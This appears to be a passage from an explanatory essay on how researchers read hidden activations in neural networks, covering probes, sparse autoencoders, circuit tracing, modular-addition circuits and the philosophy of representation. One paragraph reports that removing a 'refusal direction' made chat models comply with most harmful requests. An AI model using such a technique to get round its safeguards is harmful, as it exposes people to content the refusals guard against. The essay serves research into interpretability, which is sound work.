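It is harder to establish whether large language models work this way, because nobody knows their features beforehand. Their individual neurons are hard to read. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe each of the 307,200 neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL, and only a little over 1,000 of the descriptions predicted a neuron's activations very well. Either superposition or poor descriptions would explain this result.

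### Finding a direction and changing it

The simplest way to look for a known property is a linear probe. A researcher collects texts with and without the property, records the hidden pattern *h* for each, and trains a small model to predict the property from *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* is a direction and *b* a constant. The researcher then tests the probe on new texts. In the triangle network, a probe for French could use the direction (1, 0) and predict French whenever the dot product is above 0.25. It would be wrong only when all three features were present.

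A successful probe shows that the hidden pattern carries information about the property in an easily extracted form, but not that the network uses this information. Control experiments have cast doubt on the findings of some successful probes. A probe can also detect only properties that researchers thought to look for.

Interventions test whether a network uses a direction that is thought to represent a property. If *v* is a direction of length 1, a researcher can remove it from a hidden pattern *h* by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, or add it by replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. The network then continues its computation from the altered pattern. If its outputs change as expected for that property, this is evidence that the direction has the proposed role.

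Superposition complicates the test because the directions overlap. If we remove the French direction from the triangle network's pattern for a bridge, (−0.5, 0.87) becomes (0, 0.87), and the bridge output falls from 1 to 0.75 even though the text was not in French.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues took the average hidden activations of 13 chat models on harmful requests and subtracted each model's average on harmless ones. Removing the resulting direction made the models comply with most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The "single direction" now looks like a simplification, because Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) that a model can have several independent directions with this effect.

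### Dictionaries of directions

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being told which properties to expect. It is a second network, trained on millions of hidden patterns from the first, and it rewrites each pattern *h* in two steps:

*c* = ReLU(*Eh* + *b*), *ĥ* = *Dc* + *d*

The table *E* turns the pattern into a long list *c* of coefficients, one for each entry in a dictionary of directions. The table *D* holds those directions, each of length 1, and adds them up in the amounts given by *c* to produce the reconstruction *ĥ*. The letters *b* and *d* stand for constants. Training reduces

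‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large coefficients, so most are zero for any given pattern, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Some later versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

This objective does not refer to meaning, so a person or a language model labels each entry afterwards by describing what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. A good label should also let them predict which new texts will activate the entry. Researchers can test the label further by raising or lowering the entry's coefficient and checking whether the output changes accordingly. In 2024, Anthropic raised one coefficient in its model Claude so far that the model turned nearly every conversation to the Golden Gate Bridge.

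The objective can also favour entries that the original network does not need. In the triangle network, a French text about a bridge has the pattern (0.5, 0.87). With a dictionary of the three original directions, this is French plus bridge, with coefficients of 1 and 1 and a penalty of 2λ. Adding a fourth entry at (0.5, 0.87) reduces this to one coefficient of 1 and a penalty of λ. The objective therefore favours a separate entry for French texts about bridges, although the network uses only the original three directions to compute its outputs.

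Larger dictionaries often split one feature into several narrower ones. Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to choose between these decompositions, and they doubt that only one has to be correct. Different levels of detail may suit different purposes, as they do in biology. That seems right for many scientific questions, but in the triangle network the output weights give us a reason to count three features rather than four, whatever our purpose.

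The largest dictionary in Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) had about 34 million entries for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 entries were active on a typical token. Many of the dictionary's entries had convincing labels, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code. Researchers are still developing the method, despite later doubts about it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a collection of preliminary results, includes a version called a turn-averaged sparse autoencoder.

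### Addition with sines and cosines

Researchers have made sense of hidden activations most clearly in a network that does clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 7 = 3, because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used for language models, to do such sums on a "clock" with 113 numbers. It learned from 30 per cent of the possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly. Its hidden activations looked meaningless until they described them as sines and cosines of the inputs.

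The network in effect places each number on a circle. It represents *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle α = 360° × *ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency, and *b* by those of a matching angle β. Adding the numbers then amounts to adding the angles, which the network does using standard identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(360° × *k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is highest when *c* is correct. A single frequency wouldn't work well. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number along scores 0.998, whereas with *k* = 52 that same wrong answer scores −0.97. The trained network added up the scores from five frequencies.

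Nanda and colleagues found this scheme in the weights as well as the activations. Most units in the main hidden layer each followed a single frequency. Removing the five frequencies from the computation ruined the answers, while removing the rest did no harm. This is much stronger evidence than a set of plausible labels, because the scheme specifies what the activations should be for every input and how the later weights turn them into an answer.

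It also shows how an observer can miss an orderly code by looking for the wrong properties. A probe for even numbers or large numbers might well have found nothing of interest. No ordinary word means "the cosine of 52 times this number's angle". The researchers succeeded partly because trigonometry is an obvious thing to try on arithmetic that wraps around, and we have no such hint for most of what a language model does.

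Another network trained on the same task can work differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the clock algorithm and describes a second one, the pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210 degrees, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 225 degrees. The midpoint for 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, lies in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. All pairs that add up to 3 have midpoints on this one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line, like the cuts across a pizza. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

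The pizza network gives weaker scores to pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on a circle, because their midpoint is close to the centre, which is on every line. The midpoint of 9 and 3, for example, is exactly at the centre. The network needs several frequencies to make up for this. The clock network's scores don't depend on how far apart the two numbers are. Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart and found that small changes in design, such as the width of the network, could change which one a network learned. Some networks used both at once.

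McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both algorithms follow a single, more abstract procedure, in which each frequency narrows down the answer and the network combines the results. Whether they count as two algorithms or one therefore depends on how detailed the description is. Researchers have also found circular codes in models that were not trained specifically on arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that three medium-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and add them using a version of the clock method.

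### Following one answer through a model

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, a method for explaining how a model arrives at a particular answer. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, summarises it as a way to follow the chain of intermediate steps from a prompt to a response.

Circuit tracing uses a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations of one layer, while a transcoder is trained to reproduce what the layer's units do, so its features can replace those units. For a single prompt, the method holds parts of the computation fixed, such as which earlier tokens the model attends to. Each feature's influence on a later feature is then its activation times a weight. The result is a graph with features as points and influences as arrows, plus points for whatever the transcoder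 failed to reproduce. Researchers remove the weak arrows and group similar features by hand.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained a group of features for Texas between those for Dallas and those for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones inside the original model, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The papers also reported that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

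Such graphs gave Anthropic's researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published came from that quarter. Even a satisfying graph is simplified, because the researchers leave out most of the features. The test on the original model helps show whether an arrow reflects the model or only the dictionary. If the arrow from Texas to Austin had come only from the dictionary, swapping Texas for California would probably not have produced Sacramento.

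### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a network so that its units and weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this by forcing nearly all of a language model's weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. When each unit has so few connections, the model can't easily spread a concept over many units.

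Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it while every other unit was held at its average activation. These parts were about one-sixteenth the size of the corresponding parts in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Deleting only these parts badly damaged performance.

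The part of the model that closes strings has 12 nodes (units, or points where a unit reads or writes) and 9 connections. Early in the model, one unit becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. Later, when the string has to end, the model uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to choose the closing mark. Here the hidden activations have readable content, and the connections show how the model uses it.

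Another task was to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, because a longer list lowers the average, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes, although nobody had examined how they handle brackets. Correctly predicting a new mistake is good evidence for an interpretation, because a label chosen to fit known results could easily have failed to predict it.

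These models take a great deal of compute to train and run for what they can do, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They examined three of the 20 tasks by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Some of the nodes also responded to other things elsewhere in the training text.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many individual weights they could describe without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 candidate descriptions of those places. For each description, they restored the weight only where the description applied. A description passed only if this undid at least three-quarters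 of the damage and the description applied to no more than half of the text. They repeated the test on ten other pieces of text to get a stricter result.

| Model | Described, same text | Described, strict test on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

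The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description that passes. In Pythia, an ordinary model, 12 per cent of the weights seemed to have a good description when there were 100 to choose from, but almost none of these descriptions held up reliably on new text.

### Turning activations into sentences

A dictionary entry gives at most a short label. Some researchers instead train language models to describe a hidden pattern in sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained four of these models, called oracles, on about a million examples each. An oracle receives hidden patterns from a model and a question in ordinary language, and learns to give answers that the researchers already know. The patterns came from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model.

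Nobody knows the right answers to the most interesting questions. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that another team tested released oracles on safety questions and found about half of the free-text answers too generic to check.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe hidden activations without needing known correct descriptions. Anthropic explains in a summary that no one knows what an activation really encodes, so no one can check a description directly. The method therefore uses two copies of the model. The first turns an activation into a description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The pair is trained to keep the reconstruction error small.

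The score is the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the second copy does no better than always guessing the average pattern and 1 if it rebuilds every pattern perfectly. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after a first stage of training on summaries of the text. It rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 after full training, so 20 to 40 per cent of the variation was still missing from the descriptions.

The two copies are unlikely to have developed a private code in which words lose their usual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French, and the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

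Researchers also edited descriptions to change a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions of the description, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended its rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often. This result is more persuasive than the first because the edit didn't contain the answer it produced.

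The descriptions often contain false claims about the text, and further training doesn't make these less frequent. For example, a description may correctly identify a passage's topic as Korean historical records but include a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes are more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more reliable than those that don't.

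A more basic problem is that a description of the input text may score well on the reconstruction test. The second copy consists of the model's own early layers, so it will tend to produce a similar pattern when given a good paraphrase of the text. A high score therefore doesn't show that the description captures what the pattern stands for rather than what caused it. The editing experiments are better evidence on that point.

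### Words that a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for hidden content that a model could put into words, even if it doesn't. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, gives every token in the model's vocabulary a direction in each layer. To find the directions, they measure how a very small change to each hidden activation would affect the final layer, at the current token and all later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts, because a change might raise the chance of a word in one context for reasons unrelated to its meaning. They then use the model's ordinary output weights to translate the averages into words.

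The lens produces a ranked list of words for a hidden pattern. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the pattern's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", leaving everything else unchanged, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

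They repeated this with 50 questions that each required one unstated step. Exchanging the unstated word produced the answer that fitted the new word in 54 per cent of cases with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This exchange worked in earlier layers than exchanging the answer did, which is evidence against the idea that the direction for "spider" simply contains some of the direction for "8".

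About 25 of these word directions are active at a time, and together they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the hidden patterns, but they have a large effect on the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on 90 questions. They found the pattern for each question's unstated step by a different method, averaging hidden patterns over several prompts, and split it into a part that word directions could express and a remainder. Swapping the first part changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the remainder, which was much larger, changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they prevented the swap from affecting the word directions in later layers.

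The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the brain in which many specialised processes share a small common store. Whether or not the comparison is apt, some of the experiments distinguish content that can be read from content the model uses. In one, the model read a Spanish passage, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. Replacing it with "French" made the model name French as the language of the passage, and answer "Victor Hugo" when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when the model had to continue the passage, it kept writing in Spanish, so it evidently wasn't relying on the label for that task.

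The lens also missed information that the model was using. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires some record of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when someone asked how long the line was, and exchanging them for others changed the answer. The model must have had the information in both cases, but it was in a form that the lens could read only when the question was asked.

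### What remains unread

None of these methods accounts for everything in a hidden pattern. The dictionaries in *Scaling Monosemanticity* explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, and the sentence descriptions explain 60 to 80 per cent. These figures come from different models and layers, so they don't show which method is better. Even a missing fifth could matter a great deal, because the word directions found by Gurnee and colleagues make up less than a tenth of the variation but carry much of the reasoning.

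The reconstruction error doesn't look like just noise. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark could predict about half of it from the original activation pattern with a linear formula. Larger dictionaries also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones, which suggests that adding entries won't soon eliminate the error.

A more telling measure is how well a model works when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports this test on one layer of GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million entries. The modified GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. In Anthropic's work on circuit tracing, a dictionary replaced the main hidden units throughout an 18-layer model, and the modified model predicted the same most likely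 next token as the original only about half the time.

Many dictionary entries have no usable label. In Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65 per cent of the entries were never active in a large sample of text, so there was nothing to describe. Labels for active entries may still be too vague to predict much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that dictionaries also have gaps that are hard to foresee, so a missing entry for a property isn't good evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

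The Jacobian lens produces mostly noise in the first third of a model's layers. In later layers, its top words sometimes make no sense to the researchers, though they haven't counted how often. The words are hard to interpret partly because the lens works only with single tokens, so "prompt injection", a term for instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model, appears as two separate words. The lens also can't show how words relate to each other, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show that the spider has eight legs.

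Gurnee and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the word lists that make no sense: noise in the method, concepts without a one-token name, and real content that the researchers fail to recognise. An observer who had the modular-addition network's activations but had not yet thought of trigonometry failed to recognise real content in the same way.

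## How can content found in a network be told from content read into it?

Observers can also see content where there is none. An observer who may choose any mapping can make a hidden layer's numbers stand for almost anything, so a good fit between an interpretation and a network is weak evidence unless the interpretation could have failed to fit. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, accepts that inputs and outputs represent things in the world but finds no good reason to believe that hidden units generally do. He warns that many methods of interpreting networks rely on assumptions that no one has established. Most work on dictionaries of directions came later and makes his warning more relevant, because a dictionary with millions of entries gives an observer many more chances to find a convincing label by luck.

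### A stone that runs a program

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. By his argument, a stone warming in the sun runs a program that switches between "on" and "off" once a minute. The stone's exact physical state never repeats. If its states in four successive minutes are *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₄, and we define "on" as "*s*₁ or *s*₃" and "off" as "*s*₂ or *s*₄", the stone is on, off, on and off, as the program requires. With other definitions, it goes through the states of any other program of that kind.

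David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a program also specifies what would have happened in other circumstances. If a cloud had covered the sun, the stone would have been in some fifth state, and Putnam's mapping doesn't classify that state as on or off or specify what should follow it. A mapping must therefore also hold for states the object could have entered but didn't.

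Chalmers saw that this condition is still too easy to meet, because an object with a clock and a dial meets it for any program that takes no inputs. The clock goes through a series of new states whatever else happens, and the dial's setting can stand for the program's starting state. The interpreter then labels each combination of time and setting with the state the program would have reached. Cummins would object that the interpreter has to run the whole program to write the labels. Chalmers's own remedy was to require that the program's state consist of several variables, that each variable correspond to a separate part of the object, and that the parts affect one another as the variables do.

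### Swapping states between two runs

Researchers can put the separate parts of a neural network into any state, so they can test Chalmers's conditions by experiment. The theory behind these tests is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends as protection against "just-so" stories about what goes on inside a model.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a task that psychologists have given to children, chimpanzees and pigeons. There are two pairs of pictures, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (call the result B₁), whether the second pair matches (B₂), and then whether B₁ equals B₂.

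Geiger and colleagues also give a small network that they designed by hand. Each picture is a 0 or a 1, and the first hidden layer has four units:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = ReLU(*x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = ReLU(*x*₄ − *x*₃)

If the first two inputs are the same, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the units is 1. The hypothesis is that these two units together carry B₁.

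To test it, a researcher runs the network on (1, 1, 0, 1). Only the first pair match, so the output is "no". She then runs it on (1, 0, 0, 0), where the first pair differ, copies *h*₁ and *h*₂ from this run into the earlier one, and lets the later layers continue. Neither pair now counts as matching, so the output should change to "yes" according to the algorithm, and it does.

In general, it must make no difference whether we change the network and then translate its state into the algorithm's terms, or translate the change and make it in the algorithm:

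τ(network after change *i*) = algorithm after change ω(*i*)

Here τ translates states and ω translates changes. The equation resembles Cummins's condition for the adding machine, but it also covers changes to internal states. A network's interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the share of swaps after which it gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

Trained networks are less neatly organized than this one. In an earlier study that Geiger and colleagues describe, no groups of units in a network trained on the pairs task corresponded to B₁ and B₂, but some axes did after the researchers rotated the activation space. They trained the rotation until swaps along the chosen axes produced the predicted answers. Because this kind of search optimizes for agreement, it can find more agreement when the mapping is more flexible.

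### When the mapping does the work

Geiger and colleagues show what can go wrong with another circuit for the same task, which has two inner units. D₁ records whether the first pair match, but the rest of the circuit doesn't use it. D₂ works out the final answer from all four inputs in one step and passes it to the output. No unit records whether the second pair match, but if we define B₂ as "D₁ equals D₂", B₂ is true exactly when the second pair match.

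Even swapping appears to work. Suppose both pairs match, so D₁ and D₂ are both "yes", and we want to change B₁ to "no" without changing B₂. We have to change D₁ to "no", and our definition then requires us to change D₂ too, so that the two stay equal. The output becomes "no", as the algorithm predicts, but only because we wrote the new answer into D₂ ourselves.

Geiger and colleagues accept that this circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping lets us fully control the circuit in the algorithm's terms, but they deny that the algorithm is a good explanation of the circuit. For questions about content, Cummins's stricter verdict seems better: the circuit does not represent whether the second pair match, because the interpreter supplied that content.

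Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a trick of this sort is nearly always available. If the mapping may be any reversible function of each layer's activations, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task perfectly. The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different patterns in every layer.
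- Every layer has some pattern that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each variable of the algorithm one of its own, with at least one left over in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

Under these assumptions, the mapping can run the algorithm itself, however the network gets from inputs to outputs. Each input has its own hidden pattern, so the mapping can identify the input from its pattern, run the algorithm on that input, and write each variable on a separate axis. After a swap, the reverse mapping can look up the answer the algorithm would now give and return a hidden pattern from which the later layers produce that answer.

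The second assumption fails for the XOR network that counts its active inputs, because the network has the same hidden pattern for (1, 0) and (0, 1). No mapping can recover from that pattern which input was on, so some claims about hidden layers are false whatever mapping we use. But large networks rarely give different inputs exactly the same hidden pattern. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the assumption if their activations have unlimited precision.

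A mapping that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train such mappings. In a small network for the pairs task, swap accuracy for B₁ and B₂ fell substantially in the third layer when the mapping was a rotation, which might suggest that the network had already combined the two results by then. When the mapping was a flexible neural network, swap accuracy was almost perfect in all three layers, and it exceeded 80 per cent even when the network under study had random weights.

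They also tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Models with 31 and 70 million weights never learned this task, but the flexible mapping could match the algorithm to models of every size, and perfectly so before any training. The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start, while the accuracy of a rotation rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

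These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that already solves the task. A model that can't complete the sentence isn't using the algorithm to complete it, so the mapping must have learned the task itself. Swap accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names missing from the mapping's training set. A mapping that had found the model's own record of who gave the mango would probably have worked for other names too.

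### Many explanations of one small network

A single network can have many explanations even without flexible mappings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. They searched it exhaustively and found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that gave the right answers with everything else removed. They then read the units of each circuit as logic gates and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. They also took two algorithms for XOR and found 159 places where swaps gave perfect results, including some for each algorithm.

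One unit can have several readings. Suppose its activation is 0 when neither input is on, 0.5 when one is, and 1 when both are. The unit is an OR gate if we count activations above 0.25 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only those above 0.75. Either reading can be consistent if other units supply the information it leaves out.

The number of readings grew quickly with network size. In networks trained on a single logic gate, the median rose from 38 with two units per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, although the search skipped the largest circuits. No network had just one reading. Networks trained to compute up to four gates at once had fewer readings, perhaps because less of each network was free to vary. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but they did not test language models.

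The totals overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network can contain two copies of a unit, and then both explanations are correct. A stricter standard would also remove many readings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation faithful only if its steps closely match the activations in each layer as well as the outputs. In the example, the readings "OR" and "AND" fail this test because neither accounts for the three different activations. "Half the number of inputs that are on" passes, as does the account of modular addition in terms of sines and cosines.

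Méloux and colleagues think that choosing the simplest circuit doesn't settle which explanation is right, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a different explanation. They wonder whether we need a unique explanation. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe a system in different terms and make the same predictions. This is less reassuring for questions about content. With one input on, the unit in the example is in a "true" state on the OR reading and a "false" state on the AND reading, so the two readings can't both be right about what that state represents.

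### Random labels, random weights and random seeds

Applying a method where there is nothing to find can show how much it reads into a network. Hewitt and Liang did this for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave each word a fixed random label, so a probe could predict the labels only by memorising words. On hidden activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe and a small neural-network probe both identified parts of speech with about 97 per cent accuracy. On the random labels, the linear probe did 26 points worse, while the neural probe did only about 5 points worse. The neural probe's success with parts of speech might therefore have come largely from memorising the part of speech of each word.

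Heap, Lawson and colleagues tried a similar control on dictionaries of directions in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden activations of transformers with random weights, then had a language model label the entries. The labels predicted where entries would be active about as well as they did for trained models, probably because the text itself is orderly. Even a random transformer passes on the code for each token, so an entry can respond reliably to "bridge" in a network that has learned nothing about bridges. A good label is therefore weak evidence of learned content. Steering is a better test, since raising an entry's coefficient in a random model won't make the model write about bridges.

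The choice of dictionary also depends partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only about 30 per cent of the entries recurred across runs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses. The recurring entries are better candidates for content, but they may still not be features of the model, because training rewards every autoencoder for adding needless entries like the one for French texts about bridges.

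### Three tests for a plural direction

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for a hidden pattern to represent a property in a given task. The pattern must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to do the task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model and claims that it means "the main subject is plural". The model's task is to choose the next verb form, such as "is" or "are". To test whether the direction carries this information, she can train a probe and try it on new sentences. She needs sentences that distinguish her claim from rival claims, which simple openings such as "The dogs" can't do.

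| Text so far | Main subject plural? | Nearest noun plural? | Next verb plural? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | yes | no | yes |
| The key to the cabinets | no | yes | no |
| The keys that the boy | yes | no | no |

If the direction is high for the second text and low for the first, it tracks the nearest noun, and the claim is wrong. If it is high for the first and low for the third, where the next verb will be something like "has", it tracks the upcoming verb. Irregular plurals such as "children" help rule out a direction that only tracks the letter *s*.

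She also needs a baseline. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes how to measure what a hidden pattern adds to the information a probe already has. A probe that receives only the word "cabinet" can't determine whether the subject was "key" or "keys". If adding the hidden pattern at "cabinet" doesn't improve the probe's predictions, the direction fails the test for information.

To test whether the model uses the direction, she takes the pattern for "The keys to the cabinet", replaces its component along the direction with the one from "The key to the cabinet", and leaves the rest unchanged. If the model does use it, "is" should become more likely and "are" less likely, while its predictions about other matters should hardly change. No effect would be evidence against the claim, although the model might also encode the subject's number elsewhere. It would also be evidence against the claim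 if a random direction had the same effect or the change made the model write nonsense.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher starts from the model's mistakes. Suppose the model sometimes writes "The key to the cabinets are". If the direction explains the mistake, its value should be wrongly high, and lowering it should restore "is". If the value is correctly low and the model still writes "are", the mistake comes from somewhere else. If she can't find or produce a case in which the direction misrepresents the subject and the model relies on it, she has no support for the third condition.

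An observer can always remove such errors by changing the label. When the direction is high for "The key to the cabinets", we can say that it misrepresents the subject, or that it correctly represents "plural subject or plural noun nearby". This is Fodor's disjunction problem again. Geiger and colleagues discuss the same choice between a simple algorithm that a network follows imperfectly and a more complicated one that it follows perfectly, and suggest that we might prefer the simple one if it predicts more or if the system tends to correct its departures from that algorithm. Both reasons favour "plural subject" here. Most writers put "is" after "The key to the cabinets", so further training on ordinary text would tend to correct the mistake.

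The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objects that a language model succeeds by its own standard as long as it predicts the next token, even if an observer thinks its inner states are wrong. This objection is a serious problem for claims about truth, because a model can correctly predict a false sentence. It matters less for grammatical agreement, where a wrong state usually leads to a worse prediction.

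*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the third condition isn't needed to diagnose representation, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant for beliefs. It may be redundant as part of a definition, but testing for it is still worthwhile because the test can connect a hidden state to particular mistakes the network makes.

*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding makes claims about content less general by tying representation to a task. But the experiment with the Spanish passage supports her on this point. The model used its "Spanish" direction for some tasks and not for others, so a claim about use has to specify the task.

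### What the safeguards assume

Requiring a linear mapping excludes the trick with D₁ and D₂. If the mapping is linear, a swap makes the new value of D₂ the sum of a contribution from the part we put in and one from the part we left alone. Changing B₁ from "no" to "yes" would therefore always push D₂ in the same direction. But the algorithm requires this change to push D₂ towards "yes" when the second pair match and towards "no" when they don't.

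A linear mapping is also a better default than an arbitrary limit on complexity because of how networks compute. Each unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum, so it can directly use whatever lies along a single direction. If we need a large second network to extract a property, the later layers would need something similar to use it. Requiring a linear mapping doesn't fully guard against reading content into the network, though, since Sutter and colleagues found that swap accuracy with a rotation, which is linear, was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy.

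The restriction can also hide real content. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position as the vector's size. Separate directions for symbol and position would not describe this code. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, although some features in such models need several dimensions, such as the circles used in modular addition.

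Interventions rule out information that is present but unused, as long as the altered network still works in its normal way. Makelov, Lange and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that it may not. Suppose one hidden unit is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones but has no effect on the output, while a second unit could affect the output but is always 0. The activations are (1, 0) for plural and (0, 0) for singular. Swapping the component along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) from a plural run into a singular one gives (0.5, 0.5). This activates the second unit, which may change the output. If it does, the intervention succeeds with a linear mapping even though the network never used its information about plurals. Researchers can detect this by checking whether the units responsible for the effect also vary without an intervention.

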